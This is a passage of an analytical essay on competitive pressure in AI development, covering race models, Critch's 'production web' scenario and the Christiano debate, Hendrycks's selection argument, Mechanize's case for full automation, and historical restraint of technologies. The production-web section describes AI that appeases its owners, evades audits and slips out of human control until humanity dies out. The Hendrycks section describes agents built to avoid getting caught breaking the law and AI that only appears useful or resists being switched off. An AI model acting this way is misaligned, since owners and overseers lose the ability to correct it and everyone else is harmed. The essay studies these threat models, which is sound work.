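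The low range of hazard is perhaps the most worrying. Both firms are better off racing together than holding back together, whereas in the insurers' game both regret the outcome. Racing leaves them better off because they discount the future and count only their own lost profits, while the rest of society bears the remaining harm. Even a 2% risk each year comes to about 64% over fifty years.

Fudenberg and Koh also examined what happens if firms keep new AI systems secret for a while before releasing them. A firm that secretly breaks a pact can race until its rival finds out. If safety research moves at half of top speed and the secret lasts six months, it gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. In most of the middle range, restraint survives only if such delays are short. The finding that ignorance is safest comes from a different model, in which rivals make a single choice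 and may become reckless if they first learn that they are neck and neck. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals who can watch each other continuously can punish cheating. AI companies release systems repeatedly, so the continuous model probably fits them better, at least until one of them gains a lead that the others can't close.

A simpler game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same three ranges. Its two players must each be either always safe or always unsafe. Both choose to be unsafe if the maximum disaster risk is below about 51.5%, and both choose safety if it is above 92.1%. Between those thresholds, either outcome is stable. The thresholds are alarming, but a reckless player loses only its winnings in a disaster, and a state might think a real catastrophe far worse than missing out on a prize.

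*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this with two states that can either race towards AI far beyond human abilities or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of researchers. For a state that was sure to win, that risk would outweigh the prize if the catastrophe were more than about 5.7 times as bad as the prize was good. Both states pause if they fear catastrophe enough, and both race if they fear it less than they fear losing. In other cases, the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other, or the leading state pauses while the one behind races, hoping to overtake. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on such systems, but the paper is right on its main point, that racing can be irrational even under competition if the danger is great enough.

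*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result for two evenly matched states. Because a catastrophe would hit both alike, it cancels out when each state compares its options, and they keep racing. But the model assumes that safety improves at a fixed rate, so neither state can spend more on it. All these models' conclusions depend on numbers that nobody has measured, such as the chance of disaster and what a government would give up to avoid it. The models are most useful for showing what would have to change. A race that resembles the original insurers' game needs an enforceable penalty, while one that depends on trust may need only a credible way for rivals to check on each other.

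### The production web

The race models describe a few contestants who know they are taking risks, but ordinary commerce involves many thousands of companies, most of which don't intend to build anything dangerous. The AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote about such companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story of a "production web", humanity dies out, although no single person, company or AI system is the cause.

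The scenario begins with software that analyzes a company's cash flows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions to its managers. Managers soon find that it can also direct their staff and even settle disputes. Companies that still rely on human managers fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry. The most automated companies make deals faster, and those in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another. Robotic factories join them, and eventually the group can operate without outside companies. One member then develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

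People have little to complain about at this stage, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But the companies' AI follows objectives that nobody can interpret, which it developed early on through training that rewarded productive business practices. The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and regulators lose the records they need for audits. Even worried board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Lawsuits fail because competition law is concerned with harm to consumers, who are benefiting from low prices.

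By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies' sites are well defended and people depend on the companies for basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone. They go on producing and gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen in the air, until nobody can survive.

Critch then varies the story. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. In a much faster version, automated organisations trade in a new digital currency, and after little more than a year people can no longer stop the process.

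Critch calls what the versions have in common a "robust agent-agnostic process". His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because someone who stops to look in a shop window will hurry to catch up, and agent-agnostic because the group gets there no matter who walks in front. Competition to produce works similarly in the story. If one company keeps its human managers, others take its customers, and the economy goes on automating. Critch compares this to a control loop, such as a thermostat.

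In the restaurant example, changing the whole group's plan may be an easier way to keep one friend away than talking that friend out of going. Critch similarly argues that fixing or shutting down one AI system or company won't be enough, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which they all compete. He wants both kinds of work, and adds that group processes like these can also protect people, as the routines of very reliable organisations do.

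The retellings are weaker evidence than they may seem, because Critch wrote them all to end the same way. They show that the ending doesn't depend on whether managers or engineers are replaced first, if competition defeats every attempt to correct course. But whether competition would do that is the question in dispute.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, asked in the discussion under the post why the shareholders do so badly. A company whose AI served its shareholders would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could. Competition explains that behavior but not how the proceeds are used, and an aligned AI would use them for things its owners want. Christiano asked which decision by such a company would use its resources against its shareholders' interests.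 The machines in the story get electricity and build factories, and an aligned AI would put the same effort into securing food and oxygen if they were running out. It would also tell the board what was happening.

Christiano thought looking after people would cost too little for competition to force companies to reinvest everything and leave nothing for people. He estimated that someone who saved 95% of their income while everyone else saved 99% would lose about half of their share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, but would still be about 5,000 times as rich as before.

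Critch replied that the boards themselves would loosen their control. At first the AI chief executive meets the directors regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, and rivals that have dropped them pull ahead. The AI may warn the directors that it will follow their wishes less closely without the meetings, but they tell it to go ahead without them anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop loosening control, but they fail to reach an agreement, and competition law makes it harder to reach one. The boards face the same problem as the insurers, with board meetings in place of human claims checks.

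On this view, alignment is a matter of degree, and small faults accumulate. A system that gets 99.99% of its decisions right will still make about 100 mistakes in every million decisions. Critch also expected AI systems to reach agreements on simple aims, such as higher production, but not on complicated ones, such as safeguarding human values. Each board would accept a slight loss of alignment at every step, while wishing that other boards would not.

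Christiano disagreed, arguing that an AI that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want is plainly misaligned, and that preventing this is a central purpose of alignment research. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the 2013 race model, added that governments would intervene, because the US and China regulate companies and fight wars over much less than human extinction, and honest AI advisers would warn their leaders. He granted that the two countries might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't. Critch put the chance that two or more cultures would race each other into extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single AI system or group at about 3% at most.

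Both men thought that better alignment and better agreements would each reduce the danger, but they still disagreed about how much a company loses by keeping its AI answerable to people. Suppose an unsupervised company grows by 10% a year. If supervision cuts an equally large rival's growth to 9%, the unsupervised company will be about a third larger after thirty years, and the rival could easily survive. If supervision cuts growth to 5%, the unsupervised company will be four times as large. Neither man had measurements. Critch expected unsupervised companies to gain advantages too small to alarm regulators but large enough to matter over time, whereas Christiano expected the advantages to stay tiny unless alignment itself proved difficult.

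They also left open why the forces behind production would cooperate better than people do. Christiano asked why American widget makers would share their know-how with Chinese ones when they could sell it. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, but his suggestion didn't explain why the monopolies would turn against their owners.

Christiano is more convincing about the ending. If AI really served its owners, it is hard to see why it would let them suffocate, and keeping the air breathable for them would keep it breathable for everyone else. His objection is much less reassuring for people who own no shares, because the companies could serve their shareholders perfectly and still leave everyone else without work or influence. This is roughly the conclusion of the argument about gradual disempowerment. Critch's reply shows how owners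 might voluntarily give up supervision, but his argument that this leads to extinction still requires AI that is misaligned to some degree.

### Selection for harmful traits

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, offers a reason to expect such misalignment. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that competition among companies and armies will affect which AI systems spread, much as competition among animals affects which genes spread. He focuses on the character of the AI systems themselves, whereas the political scientist Allan Dafoe has a broader theory of how competition shapes technology.

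Natural selection doesn't require DNA. The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions, and Hendrycks thinks AI will meet them all:

- **Variation.** Individuals differ. Companies and armies will want AI agents with different goals and abilities.
- **Retention.** Each generation resembles the one before. Developers copy and modify existing systems, and even a model trained from scratch reuses earlier designs and data.
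- **Differential fitness.** Some variants spread faster than others. Customers buy more of the systems that work well, and competitors imitate them.

In Hendrycks's main example, most companies tell their AI not to break the law, but a few tell it not to get caught breaking the law. The lax companies' agents will seldom use the extra freedom, but they will do slightly better because they have more options. Suppose that lax and strict agents begin in equal numbers and that the ratio of lax to strict grows by 10% with each new version. After 20 versions, 87% of the agents will be lax. If the ratio grew by only 1% per version, the lax share would be 55% after 20 versions, but above 99% after 500. Hendrycks stresses that AI generations could be very short, so a small advantage might not take long to matter.

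He expects other harmful traits to spread in similar ways. An AI that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful. Users will probably keep an AI longer if it is hard to switch off. A system that gains money and influence can achieve more for its owner, who then has a reason to give it more freedom. These traits can spread without any AI wishing to survive, just as a cuckoo can lay its eggs in other birds' nests without understanding why.

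Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems learned from data and became more capable but harder to understand. Developers did give up transparency for performance, but this history doesn't show that their systems became more deceptive or power-seeking, which is what Hendrycks predicts.

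Hendrycks also uses "selfish" very broadly, for any behaviour that spreads an AI system at people's expense, often including taking over someone's job. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts helping to develop AI that is more intelligent and harder for people to interpret as selfish too. If ordinary automation is selfish, then competition favours selfish AI, but it doesn't follow that competition favours AI that lies to its owners or resists being switched off. Those traits would annoy the customers who decide which systems spread.

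*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, replies that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that it needn't produce selfish creatures when someone directs it. In a 2026 Quillette article, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry accepts that Darwinian selection reliably produces selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as well as in living things. But he thinks the domestication of animals is a better comparison for AI. People bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and he argues in *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* that they can do the same with AI, even in a highly competitive race.

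The comparison with dogs is a good answer to the claim that selection must turn AI against its owners, as long as the owners can see which traits they are choosing, but they may not be able to. Breeders who chose pugs for their flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe, and a company that chooses an AI for its sales figures may not notice how it makes the sales. Obedience to an owner also doesn't protect anyone else. People have bred dogs to fight as well as to herd sheep, and an army in an arms race would have reasons to select AI systems that are both obedient and aggressive. If companies were usually caught when their agents broke the law, and the penalties exceeded the gains, the strict agents in Hendrycks's example would be the ones to spread.

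## The case that full automation is inevitable and welcome

Some people who expect competition to force the adoption of AI welcome it. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers can only delay its arrival at the valley floor. They think someone will build AI that does whole jobs without human help, because it will be far more useful than AI that only assists workers. If one company declines to build it, others will, so they conclude that a company can choose only whether to hasten full automation. They think it should, because they expect the results to be very good.

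The essay and many of its critics conflate three claims about a technology: that somebody will inevitably build it once the means exist, that every society will end up using it, and that societies that use it will end up living in much the same way whatever else they decide. Nuclear weapons show that one of these claims can be true without the others. Several countries had bomb projects in the 1940s, so someone would probably have built a bomb even if the United States had not. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons today, though many more could afford them, and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

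The essay's three writers founded a company that profits if they are right. Mechanize sells the leading AI laboratories simulated workplaces, where a model attempts tasks such as fixing a faulty program and receives grades that the laboratory uses to train it. At the launch, *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) estimated the potential market at about $60 trillion a year, the total earnings of the world's workers. *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Google was discussing a deal to license some of the company's technology and hire some of its staff. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (Dina, 2026) reported a price of more than $1.5 billion for the company, which had about 35 people.

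Luke Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, suggests that Mechanize preaches inevitability because it needs to recruit engineers, and that people who believed in inevitability would not need to persuade anyone. Mechanize does end its essay with an appeal for job applicants, but it also claims that effort can change the date of full automation, which is a reason to recruit even if automation is inevitable. Drago has an opposing commercial interest, since his company, Workshop Labs, builds AI meant to serve individual people.

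### Inventions that several people make at once

The evidence that inventions are inevitable starts with cases where different people invented the same thing at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of making aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton thought it was normal for several scientists to make the same discovery, and that discoveries made only once needed special explanation. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They infer from the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020,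 and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

If several groups are close to the same invention, one group dropping out hardly delays it. Suppose five groups each have a 30% chance of succeeding in any year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 83% a year, so the average wait is 1.2 years. If one group drops out, the chance falls to 76% and the wait grows by about six weeks. If there were only two groups, losing one would add 16 months to the wait.

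Drago thinks AI depends on very few people. He cites reports that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, was turned down, and had to add another half a billion. But several companies in the United States and China are building similar models, so AI as a whole is probably closer to the case with five groups. And if Mechanize's withdrawal would delay automation by only six weeks, its participation speeds automation up by only six weeks, so the benefits it can claim credit for are as small as the harms.

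The inventors in these examples also belonged to one connected civilisation. Bell and Gray both worked on telegraphy, and Hall and Héroult had learned much the same chemistry, so isolated societies are a better test. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, the two civilisations had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, cities laid out in grids, currency, a hereditary nobility and officials who collected taxes. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. They compare this to how vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved eyes that work like cameras.

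Drago responds with counterexamples, beginning with the wheel. People in Mexico before the conquest put wheels on toys but built no carts or wheelbarrows, although the Maya had paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. The Incas loaded goods onto llamas instead of harnessing them to carts. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex for well over a thousand years. Large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states. His example from evolution is that spiders have eight eyes.

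All these things did spread eventually, but Drago points out that a prediction with no time limit can never be proven wrong. He also distinguishes diffusion from invention. Mexico City has cars because Europeans brought the wheel, which is little evidence of whether Mexicans would have built carts if left alone.

The wheeled toys are evidence about adoption, because people had the idea and didn't use it for transport. The Greek computer is a better counterexample to inevitable invention, since it shows that a technology can appear once and then vanish. Counting simultaneous inventions also leaves out everything people could have invented but never did. Simultaneous inventions do make a good case for the inevitability of technologies that many well-funded groups are already trying to build, such as AI that can do whole jobs. They don't show that inventions must come in a particular order.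 As Drago says, nothing in physics requires tools for cyberattacks to arrive before tools for defence.

### Whether everyone must adopt

Barnett and colleagues doubt that societies could restrain AI as they seem to have restrained nuclear power and human cloning. Nuclear power was easy to restrict, they argue, because coal, oil and gas did the same job at a similar price. Cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one generation. They consider nuclear weapons a fairer test because nothing else is comparably powerful, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. They also cite failed attempts at control: Catholic monarchies censored printing but couldn't stop Protestantism, smugglers got around Britain's ban on exporting machinery, and American restrictions on encryption collapsed within five years in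 the 1990s. AI could raise productivity in nearly every activity, so they expect any nation that refuses it to fall far behind.

Drago objects that the essay begins by arguing that technologies appear almost spontaneously once their preconditions exist, but ends up defending this only for technologies with a quick and overwhelming advantage. This exception could explain away any failure of the rule, because any technology a society gave up could be said to have lacked such an advantage. That is a fair complaint about using the rule to interpret the past. The rule still makes a usable prediction about AI if one can estimate AI's advantage beforehand, and that advantage may well be very large. Even so, the failed attempts to control technologies mostly show that a technology will spread to some places that want it, not that every country must use it.

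Allan Dafoe, who works on safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has a more careful theory of why societies converge, which he set out in 2015 as military–economic adaptationism. An old argument against technological determinism is that a technology only opens a door. Dafoe replied in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, that military and economic competition "forces us through". In his theory, a society may live as it likes for a while, but its way of life needs resources. If a rival gains wealth or military strength from a technology, other societies must adopt it too or risk losing their resources to the rival. They seldom wait to be defeated before they adapt. Governments try to foresee which choices would leave them vulnerable, much as aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel to avoid learning from crashes.

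Dafoe's theory holds better over centuries than over decades, and better for rival states than for a single town. He noticed that historians' conclusions depended on the scale they studied. Historians who reconstruct how particular people designed a machine find arguments, dead ends and alternatives that might have won, while those who compare whole civilisations over centuries find steady trends that no one seems to have chosen. Dafoe compares this to the study of water, where a scientist who explains ripples by wind and thrown stones would be wrong to dismiss the Moon, which explains the tides. Britain, for example, long kept a patchwork of local power stations, which the historian Thomas Hughes thought suited its local democracy, but it built a national grid when the patchwork became too expensive.

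Dafoe's main example is Japan, which restricted firearms and most foreign contact for more than two centuries. He says the Japanese forgot how to make guns, but gunsmiths continued to make some. In 1853 American steamships arrived to demand trade, and within fifteen years a new government had set out to industrialise. This is good evidence that competition can eventually force adoption. It is also evidence that adoption can be delayed for two centuries if rivals are far away. Distance would not protect a country that refused AI, but countries don't go bankrupt as hammer makers do, and many poor ones have kept their independence. How long it could hold out would depend on how much its rivals gained and whether they used those gains to coerce it.

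### Assistants or replacements

Even if every country must adopt AI, it doesn't follow that every country must replace its workers. Barnett and colleagues argue for this second claim with an example about cleaning. A cleaner with a vacuum or a robotic arm works faster but still has to be in the room. A company that makes a thousand autonomous robots can clean a thousand rooms at once without any human cleaners. Barnett and colleagues accept that AI will mostly assist people while its abilities are limited, but they expect AI that replaces workers to outcompete AI that assists them in the long run.

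If AI does nine-tenths of a job and a person must do the rest, that person can get through at most ten times as much work as before, however fast the AI is. Replacing the person with a machine will raise that limit, provided that the machine can do the last tenth well enough and at a lower cost, and that customers don't want a person to do it. Whether those conditions hold across the economy also affects what human work would be worth.

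Drago hopes that other kinds of AI could compete with full automation. People threatened with replacement would pay for tools that kept them useful. He compares this to the way McDonald's helps sell the weight-loss drug Ozempic. Individual users outnumber companies and give quicker feedback, so makers of assistants might improve their products faster. His examples include an AI trained on one person's knowledge and loyal only to that person, cheap models small businesses could run themselves, and very powerful systems for narrow problems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. He warns that the opportunity may not last, because people who have lost their wages can't buy such tools.

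Drago's best precedent is solar power. Fossil fuels once had no good substitute, but governments subsidised solar panels before they could compete, and growing production made them cheap. Barnett and colleagues accept that a technology with a good substitute is easy to restrain, and Drago replies that people can deliberately create the substitute. However, he was writing in October 2025, when he could still quote a description of AI agents as "slop". Agents have improved so much since then that assistants have less time to get ahead of them.

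Dafoe thinks steering of this kind is important but very hard. People have to find two technological paths that would both work, when finding even one is enough to start a great business. They must then foresee where each path leads, including its indirect effects, and advance the better one in a way that would not have happened without them. He suspects that historians often exaggerate how much early choices mattered, because the winning technology was usually more practical from the start. Yet he regards AI safety research as an attempt at this kind of steering, like inventing the seat belt before the car.

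Kulveit challenges the assumption that competition will always be as strong as it is now. Humanity coordinates badly at present, but he argues that it can get better at acting together, and that a civilisation able to act intentionally could choose among technologies. Dafoe's theory allows for this. He told 80,000 Hours that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era and that the world shares more of a common culture. Both changes could loosen the constraint that competition places on such choices, though he thinks the constraint still exists.

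Kulveit sees a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build AI that makes human labour worthless. One critic replied that civilisation might need a century or more to coordinate well enough, while AI will cause trouble within decades. Kulveit gave no timetable, so his argument shows that universal adoption isn't a law of nature, but not that anyone can prevent it in time.

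Believing that full automation is inevitable may also increase the pressure to automate. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) finds that the belief that AI will transform society makes people compete to be first. In the version of the insurers' game that depends on trust, persuading both firms that adoption is certain brings it about, even though both would have preferred to hold back together.

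### Why the founders welcome it

In the essay, Barnett and colleagues argue much more briefly that full automation would be good than that it is coming. They expect abundant goods, and medical advances that could greatly lengthen the lives of billions of people now alive. Automating research would speed up invention in general. They also imagine an end to chronic pain and precise control over one's moods.

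Barnett has since given a fuller defence of developing AI quickly. He opposes AI seizing power by force, which he thinks is unlikely, but considers it good or at least neutral if people willingly transfer power to AI through law and trade. He also doubts that a pause would make a violent takeover much less likely, so he thinks the lives that earlier cures would save should decide whether to pause.

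His argument depends heavily on that doubt. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. On the assumption most favorable to his argument, that full automation would immediately prevent every death, a year's delay would mean about 60 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still save lives on balance if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Anyone who thinks a year of preparation could reduce the risk that much should prefer to wait, but Barnett doubts that it could.

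Drago presses the founders on who would receive the benefits. He quotes Barnett's own guess, from earlier in 2025, that there is a one-in-three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within a century. People without adequate wages could hardly buy life-extending treatments. Mechanize expects them to live on government payments, investments and charity, and points to how much governments already redistribute. Barnett had written that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution, in which case AGI could make them worse off.

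### Whether the consequences are fixed

*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize, accepts most of the founders' determinism but warns about the result. It argues that technology and resources do much to determine how people live. Rice farmers have to organise shared irrigation, whereas a family can grow wheat by itself. Farming with ploughs rewards physical strength, and societies that relied on it became more patriarchal than those that used hoes. Like Kulveit, the essay draws a lesson from oil-rich states, and it argues that people would be unwise to rely on their rulers' kindness once governments no longer depend on citizens' work.

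This is a serious problem for Mechanize. If full automation leads to the same kind of society whatever people decide, the founders need to show that this society would be good, and their list of possible inventions doesn't show that. If it could lead to several kinds, people have more to decide than whether to speed up automation.

Ilija Lichkovski argues that much of history could have gone differently. *Human agency at stake*, a colleague's response, summarises his critique of Mechanize as the view that a few events have outsized effects and that the outcomes of technology diverge rather than converge. His leading example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov judged it a false alarm and didn't report it as an attack. Lichkovski thinks that following the rules would have led to nuclear war, but Petrov's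 superiors might also have doubted the warning. The incident suggests that one person's judgement may have mattered enormously once states had missiles, but it has no bearing on whether anyone could have prevented their invention or spread.

He also cites movable type. Chinese printers had it centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but it changed Europe much more because European printers needed only a few dozen letters, while Chinese printers needed thousands of characters. This is evidence that a technology's consequences aren't fixed, but it gives little reason to think people can choose them, since no one chose a writing system with printing in mind. Over long periods, competition may also cancel out some of these accidental differences, if societies that happen to take a weaker path have to copy stronger ones.

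*Water Above the Ocean* has a better example of choice within a trend. Britain was too small to govern a distant empire forever, so its colonies were probably going to become independent eventually, but even someone who knew this in 1770 would still have had much to decide about how it happened. The United States fought for its independence, and it still protects free speech because of its founders' priorities. Canada and Australia gained theirs slowly and peacefully. India's came with a partition that displaced millions, killed hundreds of thousands, and left border disputes that continue today.

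The speed of automation is a choice of this kind, and Barnett and colleagues concede that people can affect it. *Water Above the Ocean* acknowledges that delay can do harm. It opposes a unilateral halt to American AI and expects resistance to self-driving cars to lead to deaths. But faster progress gives societies less time to prepare for cyberattacks, engineered diseases and governments that no longer need their citizens. The essay accepts that the extra risk might be worth taking, but asks the founders to argue for it openly instead of claiming that they have no choice.

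## The case that societies can refuse or redirect technology

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds it implausible that people would do very little as AI weakens their position, as they do in most of the scenarios so far. His *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines Kulveit and colleagues' paper and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many lesser harms from AI build up until society collapses. He argues that both papers trace only the feedback that makes things worse, such as companies using their savings from automation to lobby for friendlier laws. They leave out the feedback that slows adoption, since people who lose their jobs to AI may strike or vote for politicians who promise to restrict it.

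### Where resistance might come from

Jedlička argues in part that people act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not it is true. In the same way, a sound bank can fail because its customers think it is about to. In 2026 a junior researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* points out that far better-known people had given the same warning for years, but this time it set off a political scramble. The magazine guesses that unease about AI had been growing and Coxon's posts were the final straw.

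Beliefs have more effect when people organise around them. American film and television writers struck for almost five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. Other opponents have gone on hunger strike or tried to sabotage models by planting bad training data. Jedlička notes that AI threatens many skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the workers earlier machines displaced. But he also expects AI companies, their suppliers and everyone else whose living depends on them to mobilise on the other side.

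Early choices can also be hard to reverse, which social scientists call lock-in. Britain's Parliament settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks in 1846, and most of the network still uses the width it chose. A company can withdraw a model that it keeps on its own servers, but once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it can't take them back. Early rules may also affect later models. Some Chinese models refuse to discuss politically sensitive subjects, and their successors could do the same.

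Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be global, because countries' institutions differ so much. The European Union has strict AI rules and strong protection for workers, China's government controls companies and public debate, and the United States has relied mostly on voluntary measures. The same AI system could therefore put a clerk out of work in one country and lead to a retraining scheme in another.

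Jedlička's last mechanism is a psychological response called reactance, in which people who feel that someone is taking away a freedom often become determined to get it back. An elderly man might soon unplug an AI carer that nagged him about his diet and reported him to his daughter. But people also become attached to machines, and Jedlička has better evidence for this attachment than for the resistance. He cites an experiment in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away.

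Several of these mechanisms could help AI spread. Lock-in can preserve dependence on AI as easily as it preserves safeguards, and people who love their AI companions will probably oppose restrictions on them. A country that holds back also faces the competitive pressure that Dafoe describes. Jedlička makes a good case that the future will be more turbulent than the gradual scenarios suggest, but not that the turbulence will protect people. He acknowledges that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power for decades.

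The success of resistance also depends on timing, which Jedlička says little about. The writers could stop production in 2023 because the studios still needed them. If AI could have written the scripts, a strike would not have stopped production. Resistance is therefore most powerful early on, when the harm is still small and people have the least reason to resist. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI would help security forces suppress a late revolt, and Jedlička doesn't explain why it wouldn't.

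The "social singularity" in Jedlička's title is the point at which the expectation of very powerful AI changes society enough to redirect the technology, perhaps before it exists. There were hints of this in November 2026, after Anthropic's Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the software that checked the proof, certified it in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an industry-wide cap on AI development, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...': Meta AI chief says atomic bomb discovery is 'homework problem'* reported that Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence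 was arriving, but dismissed the assumption that it was inevitable as "lazy thinking". But the same expectation can also make companies race, as Fisher and Severini found, and Jedlička offers no way to tell which effect would be stronger.

### The record of restraint

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of concern for safety or ethics. For example, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria were killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Restraint is evidently possible even when the benefits of a technology are large, but it can also be a terrible mistake.

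Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, made a similar argument in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but rarely hear about weapons that nobody built. Later generations also tend to assume that an abandoned technology never worked.

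Some technologies that societies seem to have refused may have been abandoned for other reasons. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of restraint and says that many need further study. Electric cars sold as well as petrol cars in the United States in the early 1900s, and Maas attributes their decline to the more masculine image of petrol engines, but their heavy batteries and short range explain it at least as well. Such cases show little about restraint unless we know why people gave the technologies up.

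**Biological weapons** offered armies a cheap way to kill on a huge scale, but the United States ended its offensive programme in 1969 and an international ban took effect in 1975. More than 180 countries have joined the ban, and most seem to have kept to it for half a century. The treaty has no inspectors, so enforcement rests mainly on national laws, intelligence agencies and the disgrace of being caught. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 an anthrax leak from one of its plants killed more than 60 people, and Moscow falsely attributed the deaths to tainted meat.

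The United States gave up less than it may seem when it renounced biological weapons. It already had nuclear weapons, germs act slowly and can infect the army that releases them, and Washington had good reason not to show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Grace also wonders whether biological weapons are simply not very useful. Armies have much more to lose by refusing AI, because it helps with ordinary tasks such as logistics and targeting. A ban on military AI could also be broken in secret, since a government could promise not to let AI choose targets and then change the software after the inspectors had left.

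**Human reproductive cloning.** In 1996, Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Some infertile couples and bereaved parents would have paid for human clones, and the first laboratory to succeed would have become famous. Thirty years later, nobody is known to have cloned a person. Dozens of countries prohibit it, and scientists who tried would risk their careers. The United States has no national law against it, and the United Nations has only a non-binding declaration. Grace cites genetic technologies like this as a notable example of countries holding back without an explicit agreement, even though using them might make a country more competitive. China imprisoned one of its scientists after he edited the genes of human embryos that became babies.

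Cloning resembles uses of AI that many people find repellent and few businesses need, such as imitating a dead relative, but it is much less like office automation. Most cloned animal embryos die, so the danger to a child was obvious from the start. A fertility clinic can also refuse to clone people without losing its other patients, whereas an accountancy firm that refuses AI may well lose its clients. Cloning would also take at least a generation to give a country any advantage, as Barnett and colleagues point out.

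**Nuclear power** comes closer to AI in its economic value, since it promised plentiful electricity and less dependence on imported fuel. Austria built a reactor, then voted in a 1978 referendum not to switch it on, by a margin of less than one percentage point. Its ban has lasted 48 years. Italy closed its reactors after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and Germany shut its last three in 2023. Governments had little trouble enforcing these decisions, because a reactor needs a licence and is too large to run in secret. France, meanwhile, came to get about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear plants.

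Austria shows that a rich country can refuse a major technology, in this case nuclear power, for decades and remain rich. It could do so because it had hydropower and could burn gas or import electricity, some of it from its neighbours' reactors. Reactor construction also slowed worldwide partly because reactors became very expensive to build. A government could restrict the training of the most powerful AI models in a similar way, because the largest data centres are about as easy to find as power stations and need permits and a great deal of electricity. Controlling a model that people had already downloaded would be far harder.

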